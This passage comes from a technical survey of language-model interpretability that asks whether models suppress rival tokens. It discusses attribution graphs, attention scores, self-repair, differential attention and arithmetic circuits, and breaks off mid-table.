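In the four-node example, tracing back from "Paris" gives S two thirds of the credit but doesn't show that S also lowers "Lyon". Tracing back from "Lyon" gives R half the credit and leaves out S. This method works for finding which cues support a prediction, which was Ding and colleagues' goal. But it can't support the claim that a model works mainly by amplification, because it excludes edges that don't support the prediction from the start.

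### Testing whether an edge is real

A graph describes the substitute model, so researchers need to check it against the original. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how the activity of later features changed. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. But they calculated influence without signs and used the absolute value of each effect, so the correlation shows that the graph is fairly good at identifying which features matter to one another. It doesn't show that the graph's negative edges are really negative.

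Testing a single edge directly provides limited evidence because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen in these experiments too. Changing a source that has a negative edge to a feature therefore has nearly the predicted effect on that feature by construction. Comparing the later effects is more informative. When the researchers perturbed both models, the resulting changes in internal state were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

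Strong interventions can confirm the direction of an effect but exaggerate its size. To change the output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation rather than to zero. In the example, setting S to −2 would change its edge to "Lyon" from −1 to +1. "Lyon" would then receive 2 more from S than on the normal run, twice what S took away. To measure how much S suppresses "Lyon", one would set S to zero, let attention and normalisation respond, and record both logits separately.

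### What attention attribution recovers

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain why heads attend where they do. Before its own softmax, a head calculates a score for each pair of positions. If the current position has features with activations a(i) and directions u(i), and an earlier position has features with activations b(j) and directions v(j), the score is

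Σ a(i) b(j) × (u(i) · M v(j)) + terms for biases and errors,

where the sum runs over all pairs of features and M is a matrix that combines the head's weights for queries and keys. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important attention heads match features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the current position with similar features at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other common names for aunts.

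The clearest case of inhibition comes from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend when two features fit together and so favor "Yes", and "discordance heads", which attend when the features clash and so favor "No". The pair of features for "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads. The pair for "banana" and "red" does the reverse.

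This is close to explicit competition, because the same evidence activates the pathway for one answer and inhibits the pathway for the other. The competition happens in the attention scores rather than the logits, so a graph with frozen attention would miss it. When the researchers reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This confirms that the heads matter, but the intervention affected both sets of heads at once, so it doesn't separate the benefit of activating one pathway from that of inhibiting the other. The same heads also seem to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

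The method explains the scores better than it explains the resulting attention. A softmax converts the scores for all positions into attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" because that score is high or because the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative terms at every position but cannot automatically find the important ones. Their graphs also use features of the residual stream instead of transcoder features, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

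Other circuit graphs include separate nodes for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, has such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, built with a method from the OpenMOSS group. These graphs combine transcoder features with interpretable attention units and list what contributed to each unit's attention. The site's examples include the prompt about Dallas.

### Feedforward loops

In a feedforward loop, a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediate node. The term comes from research on gene regulation. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, and incoherent if they have opposite signs. Each of the three edges can be positive or negative, so there are eight combinations, four coherent and four incoherent.

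| Loop | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three edges positive | raises target | raises target | Coherent |
| S inhibits R and "Lyon", R supports "Lyon" | lowers target | lowers target | Coherent |
| Source inhibits target but supports its supporter | lowers target | raises target | Incoherent |

A coherent loop can therefore be entirely suppressive, as in the four-node example. In an incoherent loop, the net effect depends on the sizes of the edges. If the direct edge subtracts 1 and the indirect path adds 3, the source raises the target by 2 despite its negative edge.

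Lindsey and colleagues noted a coherent loop in Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, where "Dallas" supports "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". A self-published post from 2026 examined six of the strongest loops in a graph for the same prompt and found only one negative edge. In that loop, a "say a capital" feature in layer 14 activates a similar feature in layer 15, which activates another in layer 16, but the direct edge from the layer 14 feature to the layer 16 feature is negative. The post interprets this incoherent loop as the generic response dampening itself while the specific answer, "Austin", wins.

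That interpretation needs more evidence. The post doesn't compare the negative edge with the indirect path, so the net effect on the layer 16 feature could be positive. The generic feature is also not clearly a rival, since it has positive edges to features for "Austin" in another of the six loops.

An experiment with a different model also suggests that generic capital features can help the right answer. *ADAG* (2026) reports that artificially changing the activity of a group of features labelled "capital city first token" in Llama 3.1 8B made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. The same graph contained many weak groups related to other states and their capitals, but these hardly affected the output. When the researchers changed a group labelled "western state capitals", "Austin" still had a probability of 96.5%. Features for rival answers can thus appear in a graph without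 competing strongly enough to require suppression.

Negative edges can also lead to the winning token. In the same post's graph for a request for bomb-making instructions, a feature for controversial topics lowered the logit of "I", the first word of the refusal. The model still gave "I" a probability of 99.98%. By itself, this edge dampens confidence in the answer without suppressing any competing token.

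### Counting loops across tasks

The post also counted patterns of three connected nodes in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, covering tasks such as factual recall, arithmetic and code. For each graph, it compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomly rewired versions. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in every graph, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations.

A forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against work that relies on language models. That rule concerns how the author wrote the text, not whether the counts are right, and others can check the counts using the public code. One result casts doubt on the comparison. The post says that the random graphs, like the real ones, contain only edges from earlier to later layers. Yet it reports that patterns in which two nodes affect each other are 15 to 17 standard deviations rarer in the real graphs than in the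 random ones. Such patterns can't occur if edges only run forwards, so the random graphs must have contained some backward edges. In a forward-only graph, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop, so at least some of the apparent excess of loops could come from the order of the layers.

The count also ignores the signs of edges, so a loop with three positive edges counts the same as one in which a feature suppresses a rival both directly and indirectly. The post reports that graphs for code had the most extreme raw scores, but this is not evidence of more inhibition in code. Raw scores for feedforward loops rise strongly with the number of edges (rank correlation 0.86), so larger graphs could produce high scores for any task. Correcting for graph size reduces this correlation to −0.02. The corrected profiles of different tasks are very similar, and no two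 tasks resemble each other more than randomly chosen groups of graphs do. The strength of 11 of the 16 patterns varied between tasks, though the author describes the task labels as coarse and the samples as small.

None of these studies counts positive and negative edges separately by task. A useful count would require comparing graphs of similar size, including the logits of the main competing tokens even when their probabilities are low, and adding features that are inactive on the prompt but active on a close variant. Without these steps, graphs for tasks where the model is very confident would tend to show little suppression of competing tokens, whether or not the model relied on it.

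## Whether models need suppression

A trained model can depend heavily on components that lower tokens' scores, even if a model trained without them would predict text almost as well. Removing one of these components from a trained model tests only whether the model depends on it, because the rest of the model developed alongside it. The result is hard to interpret by itself, because later components often make up for the loss. To find out whether suppression is necessary, researchers have to train another model that can't use it.

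### How later components hide a loss

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the two-name circuit, "backup" heads began to promote the right name. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

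The study compared two measures of each layer's importance to the model's leading token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that token's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would usually be expected to be larger, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts the later layers that read it.

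In this example with invented numbers, removing an attention layer changes what two later components do.

| Contribution to the logit of "baseball" | Intact model | Layer removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer being tested | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Late MLP | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Rest of the model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.5 | 3.9 | −0.6 |

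The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.6, so the later components restore 70% of the loss. Half of that comes from a component that promotes "baseball" more, and half from one that suppresses it less.

McGrath and colleagues found both responses. After they removed an attention layer, a later one often promoted the leading token more strongly, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lower the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. Compensation tracked the removed direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where that effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from late MLPs. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model, but the model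 McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it.

The late MLPs are probably dampening confidence, since they lower the leading token's score on factual prompts that the model can answer correctly. When a component that promotes this token is ablated, the late MLPs lower the score less. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small also suppresses the token less, because it attends to tokens that the model is about to predict. Ablation experiments therefore make promoting components look less important than they are.

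Self-repair could also hide the importance of a suppressing component, if other components lower the same token's score more after that component is removed. This may have happened when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the main suppressing head in the largest Pythia model.

### Repair without a repairer

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

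change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

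Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so the divisor falls from S to S′ and everything else in the vector counts for more. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalisation appears to repair 38% of the loss. But normalisation rescales all the remaining logits by the same factor, so it can't change their order.

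Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure, because self-repair is so noisy that they had to limit the values for individual tokens to between 0 and 100%.

A few neurons in the last MLP layer also account for much of the repair. These neurons often lower the correct token's score in the intact model and lower it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons contribute on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

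Normal use of a model never involves ablation, so it's unclear why self-repair exists. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components occasionally fail during training, which would favor backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of how models refine a prediction. If each layer corrects whatever error remains, a later layer can partly compensate for a missing component.

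### Layers that undo each other in normal use

Components also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reverse the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this pattern.

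The correction depends on the earlier layer's output. Doubling that output in the next layer's input made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the output was removed, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, much as in self-repair. The correction is also selective. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer tends to cancel some almost completely and reinforce others by about half.

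Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, although they didn't test this directly. This process resembles promotion followed by suppression, but it acts on features inside the model rather than on candidate tokens. Many of these features may have little effect on the logits of the chosen token's close competitors. Numbers, brackets and line breaks have more corrections than ordinary words, which the researchers attribute to their dependence on context. This is at most indirect evidence that arithmetic and code need competition between candidate tokens.

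The pattern is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. That doesn't show that models need it, because training can also produce workarounds for weaknesses in the architecture. Patrawala and colleagues propose testing whether the pattern is such a workaround by changing the architecture so that layers correct each other less. If the changed model predicted text better, the correction would look like a drawback of the current design.

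### Attention weights below zero

Every useful model dampens some tokens relative to the vocabulary mean, so researchers can only allow or forbid particular ways of subtracting. One way is to use negative attention weights, which standard attention heads can't have.

Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced such weights in *Differential Transformer* (2024). Each head calculates two sets of attention weights and uses

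softmax(scores₁) − λ × softmax(scores₂),

where λ is learned. The researchers expected both sets to include similar attention to irrelevant text, which the subtraction would cancel, as noise-cancelling headphones cancel background sound. They trained models with 830 million to 13 billion parameters. According to the fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicts text as well as a standard one with 11 billion. In a retrieval test with six facts in a 4,000-token text, two of which the model had to find, a 3-billion-parameter differential model scored 85%, compared with 55% for a standard one.

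Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own Differential Transformer because the original model's weights weren't public. They found evidence against the idea that subtraction makes attention more selective. The two sets of attention weights overlapped most on unimportant tokens, but after subtraction the attention was generally more spread out than in a standard model and had fewer values near zero. Many of the resulting weights were negative, and on the two-name task, for example, the model could give the irrelevant name a negative weight.

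Kong and colleagues attribute the benefits to the wider range of functions that negative weights allow, less duplication between heads, and easier training. Training became less stable when they fixed λ instead of letting the model learn it. Negative weights alone therefore can't explain the large gains in *Differential Transformer*.

They also added a similar operation to existing models. If O is a head's output, the modified head uses O − λf(O), where f is a learned projection. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 64.2, a larger gain than other ways of training on the same data produced. But a 26-point gain on one test of pronoun resolution accounts for 2.4 of those 4 points. The operation isn't always suppression either, despite the minus sign, because f(O) can point in any direction. In some heads, it mainly amplified the output.

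### Training with and without negative sense weights

A Backpack language model gives a cleaner test, because it combines information about words in one simple step. It assigns each token in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, called senses. A transformer computes a weight for each sense of each token in the text so far, and the logits are a linear function of the weighted sum of these vectors. In the original design the weights can't be negative, so when "bank" appears in a financial text, the model can give its river sense little or no weight but can't subtract it.

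In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) replaced these weights with a difference of two softmax functions, as in differential attention, which allows weights to be negative. They trained models of about 70 million parameters on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probability. Negative weights reduced perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52, averaged over three training runs. A standard transformer of about the same size scored 21.09, so the change closed 31% of the gap.

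The new design also has a second set of weights and lets the total weight vary. Skianis and colleagues trained controls to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of subtraction.

| How the model weights senses | Perplexity | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One set, no negative weights | 24.60 | none |
| Two sets added together | 24.30 | 28% |
| One set, multiplied by a learned factor | 24.51 | 9% |
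| Differential design with λ fixed at zero | 24.55 | 5% |
| Cog Attention | 24.72 | −11% |
| Differential design | 23.52 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that about three quarters of the gain comes from negative weights. *NDT* (2026) proposes instead that the two sets in differential attention help because they specialise in different information, and that models should combine them constructively rather than subtract one from the other. In the Backpack, however, the control that added two sets gave only a small part of the benefit.

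However, not every kind of negative weight helps. Cog Attention, as *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes it, applies a softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs. In the Backpack, it produced many negative weights but did no better than the original design. Unrestricted weights did worse, at 26.67. Each control was trained only once, but the difference between the controls and the full design is much larger than the variation between runs.

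### Dependence without much need

Skianis and colleagues then removed the subtraction from the finished model, for example by setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. A model that never had negative weights reached 24.60, about one point worse than the intact differential model.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty, so we can compare the two results by taking logarithms. Removing subtraction after training increases the penalty by ln(350/23.5) = 2.70, about 60 times the increase from training without it, which is ln(24.60/23.52) = 0.045. The researchers explain that the senses and the positive weights adapt to subtraction during training, so they no longer work properly without it. Removing it afterwards also gives the model combinations of weights it never saw in training. The removal result alone would therefore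 lead us to greatly overestimate how much the architecture needs subtraction.

The benefit is also smaller in larger models. Negative weights reduced perplexity by 4.4% at 70 million parameters, 2.9% at 170 million and 2.5% at 350 million, although the larger two models were trained on different text. These two relied on subtraction about as much as the smallest did, and removing it raised their perplexity to 252 and 376.

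This experiment tests negative sense weights, not suppression in general. A sense vector can raise some tokens and lower others even with a positive weight, so the original Backpack can still lower a rival token. But it can't reverse the effect of a sense when the context rules that sense out.

### What subtraction adds

Non-negative weights that sum to one can only produce an average. Suppose the finance sense of one token is the vector (1, 0) and that of another is (0, 1). A single set of such weights can produce any point on the line segment between them. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 produce (1.5, −0.5), which lies beyond the end of that segment.

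Skianis and colleagues trained small models to produce targets like this one. With one sense per token, the original design had a squared error of 0.275 and the differential design had almost none. The original design's error fell to 0.092 with four senses, 0.028 with eight and 0.002 with 16, because senses can cancel one another when a model has enough of them. The researchers scored the vectors rather than the resulting logits because both designs had solved an earlier version of the task by making the token embeddings longer. A model can therefore rank the right token first without this kind of subtraction.

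In the trained language model, negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight. The weights are more evenly spread than in the original design, and fewer are close to zero. Like Kong and colleagues, the researchers conclude that subtraction expands what the model can express and doesn't sharpen its selection.

The model does sometimes use subtraction to choose between meanings. Moving "bank" from a river context to a financial one raises the weight of its finance sense from 0.33 to 0.46 and lowers that of its river sense from −0.10 to −0.50. But this does not appear to be the main use of negative weights. If it were, removing them should do the most harm after words with many meanings, yet it increased the penalty by 2.45 after words with one meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. A separate test of whether the sense weights distinguish word meanings also found no clear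 advantage, although the models may have been too small for the test to be informative.

### Subtraction that ordinary transformers already have

Skianis and colleagues argue that standard transformers gain little from negative attention weights because they can already subtract elsewhere. An attention head multiplies its input by value and output matrices, which can contain negative numbers. A head can therefore attend to "love" with a positive weight and still lower the logit of "love", as the copy-suppression head does. A Backpack has no such matrices in its final step, and its sense vectors can't change with the context.

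Their results fit this argument. At 70 million parameters, a differential transformer had a perplexity of 21.00, almost the same as the standard transformer's 21.09. When they also used differential attention in the transformer beneath the differential Backpack, perplexity rose from 23.52 to 24.78. These comparisons use single runs of small models.

The argument is harder to reconcile with the large gains in *Differential Transformer*. Its models were at least ten times as large and read texts at least four times as long, so they may have had more irrelevant text to cancel. Negative weights could also make a function easier to learn even if a standard transformer can represent it. A standard head applies the same matrices to everything it reads, so copying "Mary" while subtracting "John" may take two heads, whereas a differential head can do both at once. Kong and colleagues found that differential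 heads duplicate one another less, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test whether the heads use the saved capacity to suppress rival tokens.

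## When a few close rivals make suppression worthwhile

Suppressing a wrong token can free up only the probability that the token holds. If "Lyon" has 50%, suppressing it could help "Paris" a great deal, but if "Lyon" has 1%, "Paris" can gain at most one percentage point. This is a reason to expect models to suppress rivals explicitly in some tasks and not in others, and the possible gain can be calculated from the softmax.

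### The value of lowering one rival

Call the right token A and one of its rivals B. Training rewards a model for increasing the logarithm of A's probability, which is

log p(A) = z(A) − log Σ exp(z(u)).

If A's logit rises slightly and the others stay the same, the first term grows at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of p(A), so A's log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p(A). If B's logit falls instead, only the second term changes, and A's log-probability rises at a rate of p(B).

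The probabilities of all the wrong tokens add up to 1 − p(A), so raising A's logit has the same effect as lowering every rival's logit by the same amount. Lowering B's logit alone has a fraction of that effect, equal to B's share of the wrong probability. In the table, A always starts at 50%, so raising its logit has a rate of 0.5, and raising it by 1 takes A to 73.1%.

| Rivals | Rate from lowering the strongest one | Compared with raising A | Probability of A after lowering that rival by 1 |
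|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50% | 0.50 | equal | 73.1% |
| One at 40%, ten at 1% | 0.40 | four fifths | 66.9% |
| Five at 10% | 0.10 | a fifth | 53.4% |
| Fifty at 1% | 0.01 | a fiftieth | 50.3% |

Suppressing individual tokens should therefore help when most of the probability on wrong tokens is concentrated in a few rivals that the model can identify. This may be the case in arithmetic and code. When a model has nearly worked out a sum, its probability may be split mainly between 42 and 43, while a story may have dozens of acceptable next words. This explanation is a hypothesis about both how the probability is distributed and how the model responds to it.

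The same calculation could explain why copying came before suppression in Pythia's training. A model that still spreads its probability evenly over about 50,000 tokens gains almost nothing from lowering the probability of any one of them.

### Limits of the argument

These rates describe what training could reward, which may differ from what the model learns. Lowering B by a small amount also helps at most as much as raising A by the same amount, because B's probability can't exceed 1 − p(A). A model that can already raise A therefore needs another reason to lower B as well, such as clearer evidence against B than for A.

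Training also averages over many prompts. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 50% on a thousand prompts, and B is right on half of them. Lowering B on all thousand would make the predictions worse on average, however few rivals there are. Suppressing B helps only if something in the text indicates when B is wrong, and a component that can detect this could often use it to raise A.

Nor can a component set logits one at a time, because it writes a vector that affects many of them. If e(A) is A's row of the unembedding matrix and we leave normalisation aside, the log-probability rises fastest when the final vector moves in the direction

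e(A) − r,

where r is the average row of the rivals, weighted by their probabilities. With a single rival, r is simply B's row, so the best direction supports A and opposes B, as in explicit competition. With fifty equally likely rivals whose rows have the same length and are at right angles to one another, r is only about a seventh as long as one row, and the best direction is almost pure promotion. But if the fifty rows are similar, r stays long, and one vector can lower all fifty tokens at once. The GPT-2 neurons that lower every year token do something like this. Suppression can therefore pay against many rivals too, provided that they share a direction and A doesn't.

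Close rivals raise a different problem, because their rows may overlap with A's. Suppose the rows of A and B, measured from the average row of the vocabulary, each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. A component can then add one of three vectors of length 1.

| Vector added | Change in A | Change in B | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along A's row | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
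| Raises A, leaves B unchanged | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Along A's row minus B's row | +0.32 | −0.32 | +0.63 |

Simple promotion separates the two tokens poorly because it raises both. Almost all of the improvement over simple promotion comes from no longer raising B, and lowering B adds only 0.03. When two tokens are this similar, a model has to promote the feature that distinguishes them, which it can do with or without suppression.

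The argument is strongest when two tokens, A and B, hold all the probability, but this is also where it is hardest to test, because raising A's logit gives the same output probabilities as lowering B's by the same amount. A good test would therefore record each logit relative to the vocabulary mean. It would also compare prompts where the model is equally sure of A but the remaining probability is either on one rival or spread over many. If the argument is right, components should lower the strongest rival more when the remaining probability is on one rival. Several studies outside arithmetic and code have examined choices between two strong candidates, but none makes this comparison.

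### A stored fact against a false statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts that contain a false statement and then repeat it without its last word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt supports "Google", while the fact the model learned in training supports "Apple". All 10,000 prompts were about facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. They mainly studied GPT-2 Small and repeated much of the analysis with Pythia-6.9B.

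GPT-2 Small ranked the copied answer above the stored fact on 96% of the prompts, and Pythia did so on about 70%. In GPT-2, the logits of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, mainly because attention heads that read "Google" in the prompt promoted it more than "Apple".

The heads that favour "Apple", the stored fact, over "Google", the copied answer, do so mostly by suppressing "Google". Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 70% of these heads' direct contributions. These two are the negative heads from the two-name circuit. Ortu and colleagues recorded their effects on the two logits separately. They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head does, and raise the logit of "Apple" less than the average head in their layers. They also attend to "Google" rather than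 to "iPhone", the word from which the model recalls the fact.

Ablating both heads cut the share of prompts on which the stored fact won from 4.13% to 0.65%, so more than four fifths of its wins depended on them. But the fact rarely won even with the heads intact, and on most prompts they lowered the leading answer's score without changing the winner, which is confidence dampening. When they did change the winner, whether this counts as rival suppression depends on which answer is right. Ortu and colleagues treat the stored fact as the mistake because the prompt asks the model to redefine the iPhone's maker, so on their view the heads suppress the right answer.

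Strengthening the heads can make their effect much larger. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the stored fact won on about half of the prompts. The same change to three heads in Pythia also raised the share to about half, from 30%. Five worked best of the four factors they tried, and they applied it after the attention softmax, so the attention weights no longer added up to one. This shows that suppression could determine which answer wins, but not that it normally does. For Pythia's heads, they report only the difference between the two logits, so the evidence that the heads lower "Google" rather than raise "Apple" comes from GPT-2. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had earlier used prompts about capital cities and found more heads that could favour the stored fact, but they had difficulty strengthening it by scaling attention.

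Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups by how similar the two answers were in a separate set of word vectors. The stored fact won more often when the answers were similar, and it won almost 45% of the time in Pythia's most similar group. This could be because the answers' rows overlap, so that a head that copies one answer also raises the other, or because the copied answer is suppressed more strongly. Measuring the suppressing heads separately in each group would help decide between these explanations.

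This is clear evidence of suppression between two identifiable candidates, but it doesn't show that the suppression happens because there are so few, since head 10.7 suppresses copied tokens throughout ordinary text. Its rule resembles the gradient in one respect, because the head attends most to the tokens the model is about to predict, which are the ones most worth lowering when they are wrong.

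### Two colours and two people

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied an even simpler contest in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt assigns colours to two people and leaves the model to complete a sentence about one of them, as in "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". Changing the final "Lina" to "Niko" makes the rival, "blue", the right answer, although the facts are the same.

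In the middle layers, the models' activations at the queried name contain a component that depends on whether the two colours match. This component is largely the same whichever person the prompt asks about, so it can't by itself indicate which colour to choose. Shu shows that it can still affect the choice if later layers respond to it differently depending on the question. To trace this in Qwen and Llama, Shu changed the component slightly while keeping the outputs of selected late attention layers, late MLPs or both at their original values.

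The table gives the effect on the models' preference for the queried person's colour, in thousandths of a logit, scaled to a doubling of the component.

| Path through the selected late layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses both | +4.17 | −0.69 |
| Attention only | +4.20 | −12.68 |
| MLPs only | −2.54 | −0.07 |
| Attention and MLPs | −0.63 | +6.01 |
| Total | +5.19 | −7.43 |

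In Llama, paths through both attention and MLPs offset almost half of the effect of attention alone. In Qwen, MLPs offset part of the effect of the other paths. In GPT-2, the total was close to zero. The pathways therefore compete in that they push the same preference in opposite directions. This may not be explicit competition, because Shu measures only the difference between the two logits, not which one changed.

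The effects are also very small, with neither total reaching a hundredth of a logit. Their direction isn't stable either. Adding one fixed vector to Qwen's activations strengthened the preference for the right answer on prompts with orange and purple, but weakened it on prompts with different words and the answers red and blue. A pathway that helps the right token on one set of prompts may therefore hurt it on another.

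The original activations contain larger opposing contributions. In Llama, late attention layers moved the logit difference by 1.22 towards the other person's colour, while MLPs moved it by 0.25 towards the right one. Qwen had the same pattern, with 0.76 and 0.12. The attention effect could come from copy suppression of the right colour, promotion of the wrong one, or both. The wording may also be partly responsible, because "Now Lina wears" could imply that she has changed clothes.

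### The same facts with opposite answers

In a true-or-false question, the correct answer has exactly one rival. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) describes small graphs by stating whether A links to B, B to C, and A to C. One question asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and another asks whether A links directly to C. If the path exists but the direct link doesn't, the same facts require "True" for the first question and "False" for the second.

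The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models, which ranked the right answer first on 89% to 100% of such prompts. In all five, disturbing the same attention heads affected later parts of the model differently depending on the question. In Gemma and Qwen, they also switched the internal representation of a single link from absent to present, or the reverse. This moved the answer by 13 to 17 more logits in Gemma, and 36 to 52 more in Qwen, when the link was relevant to the question than when it wasn't.

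A further experiment suggests how the models avoid the conflict. This time, the question specified which of two facts to read. Mohapatra and Bassett averaged the difference between the activations for the two questions and added it at an early layer, without changing the text. Both models then gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and still gave the right answer on all 512 where the answers were the same.

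The edit also changed what late heads responded to. The researchers measured the mean squared change in a head's output when a fact switched between absent and present. For one head in Gemma's layer 32, this fell from 16.4 to 0.14 for the first fact and rose from 0.21 to 16.7 for the second. This head therefore barely responds to whichever fact the question doesn't ask about. If most late components behave this way, the model selects its evidence before it promotes an answer, and there may be no well-supported rival left to suppress.

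This would weaken the case for suppression at the output, even with only two possible answers. But the experiment can't rule out such suppression, because the effects on the answer are again differences between two logits. The earlier selection could also involve inhibition, as when S-inhibition heads redirect attention in GPT-2 Small. The late heads contribute little individually. Restoring either of the two heads studied in each model to its original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, though other components may have compensated for the change.

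### Rating graphs for competition

A survey of many prompts could show whether competition between candidates is common. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built attribution graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages in Gemma-2-2B. One language model sorted the features into labelled groups, and another scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including "parallel / competing computation". The passages suit the question fairly well because the researchers kept only those where the model's top prediction was right but had a probability of at most 80%.

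Patel and colleagues don't report how many graphs scored highly on this criterion, or whether scores differed between kinds of text. They used the scores to choose ten graphs for closer inspection and describe two of them. In one, the passage ends "won the Academy Award for Best", and the model predicts "Animated". The most likely next words all belong to award categories, and each category has its own group of features. Patel and colleagues conclude that the model promotes several plausible continuations in parallel. This is competition through the softmax, since they report no category that lowers another.

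Tallying the scores would not answer the question either, because the criterion covers both rival candidates and separate pathways that cooperate on the same answer. The scoring model received group names and feature descriptions but no signed edges, so it couldn't distinguish a group that suppresses a rival from one that only promotes a different answer. The count of feedforward loops in Neuronpedia's graphs had the same weakness.

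The labels are even less informative for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 group labels named an arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits or other symbols in the prompt, so searching the labels could easily miss competition between neighbouring numbers.

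## Arithmetic and the choice between neighbouring numbers

When a model answers "36+59=", the right token is "95", but several wrong numbers are partly right. The numbers 94 and 96 are close in size, and 85 has the right last digit. Arithmetic is a natural place to look for explicit competition if suppression helps most against a few strong rivals, though a model can also single out one number by adding up partial clues, without lowering any candidate's score.

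### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku gets this right, as it does every sum of two numbers below 100. Early features pick out the rough size, the exact value and the last digit of each number. Two paths of different precision use the size and value to estimate the sum at about 92. A third path supports sums that end in 5, starting from a feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The paths combine late in the model, both in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output.

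In this example with invented votes, the two size paths count as one.

| | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
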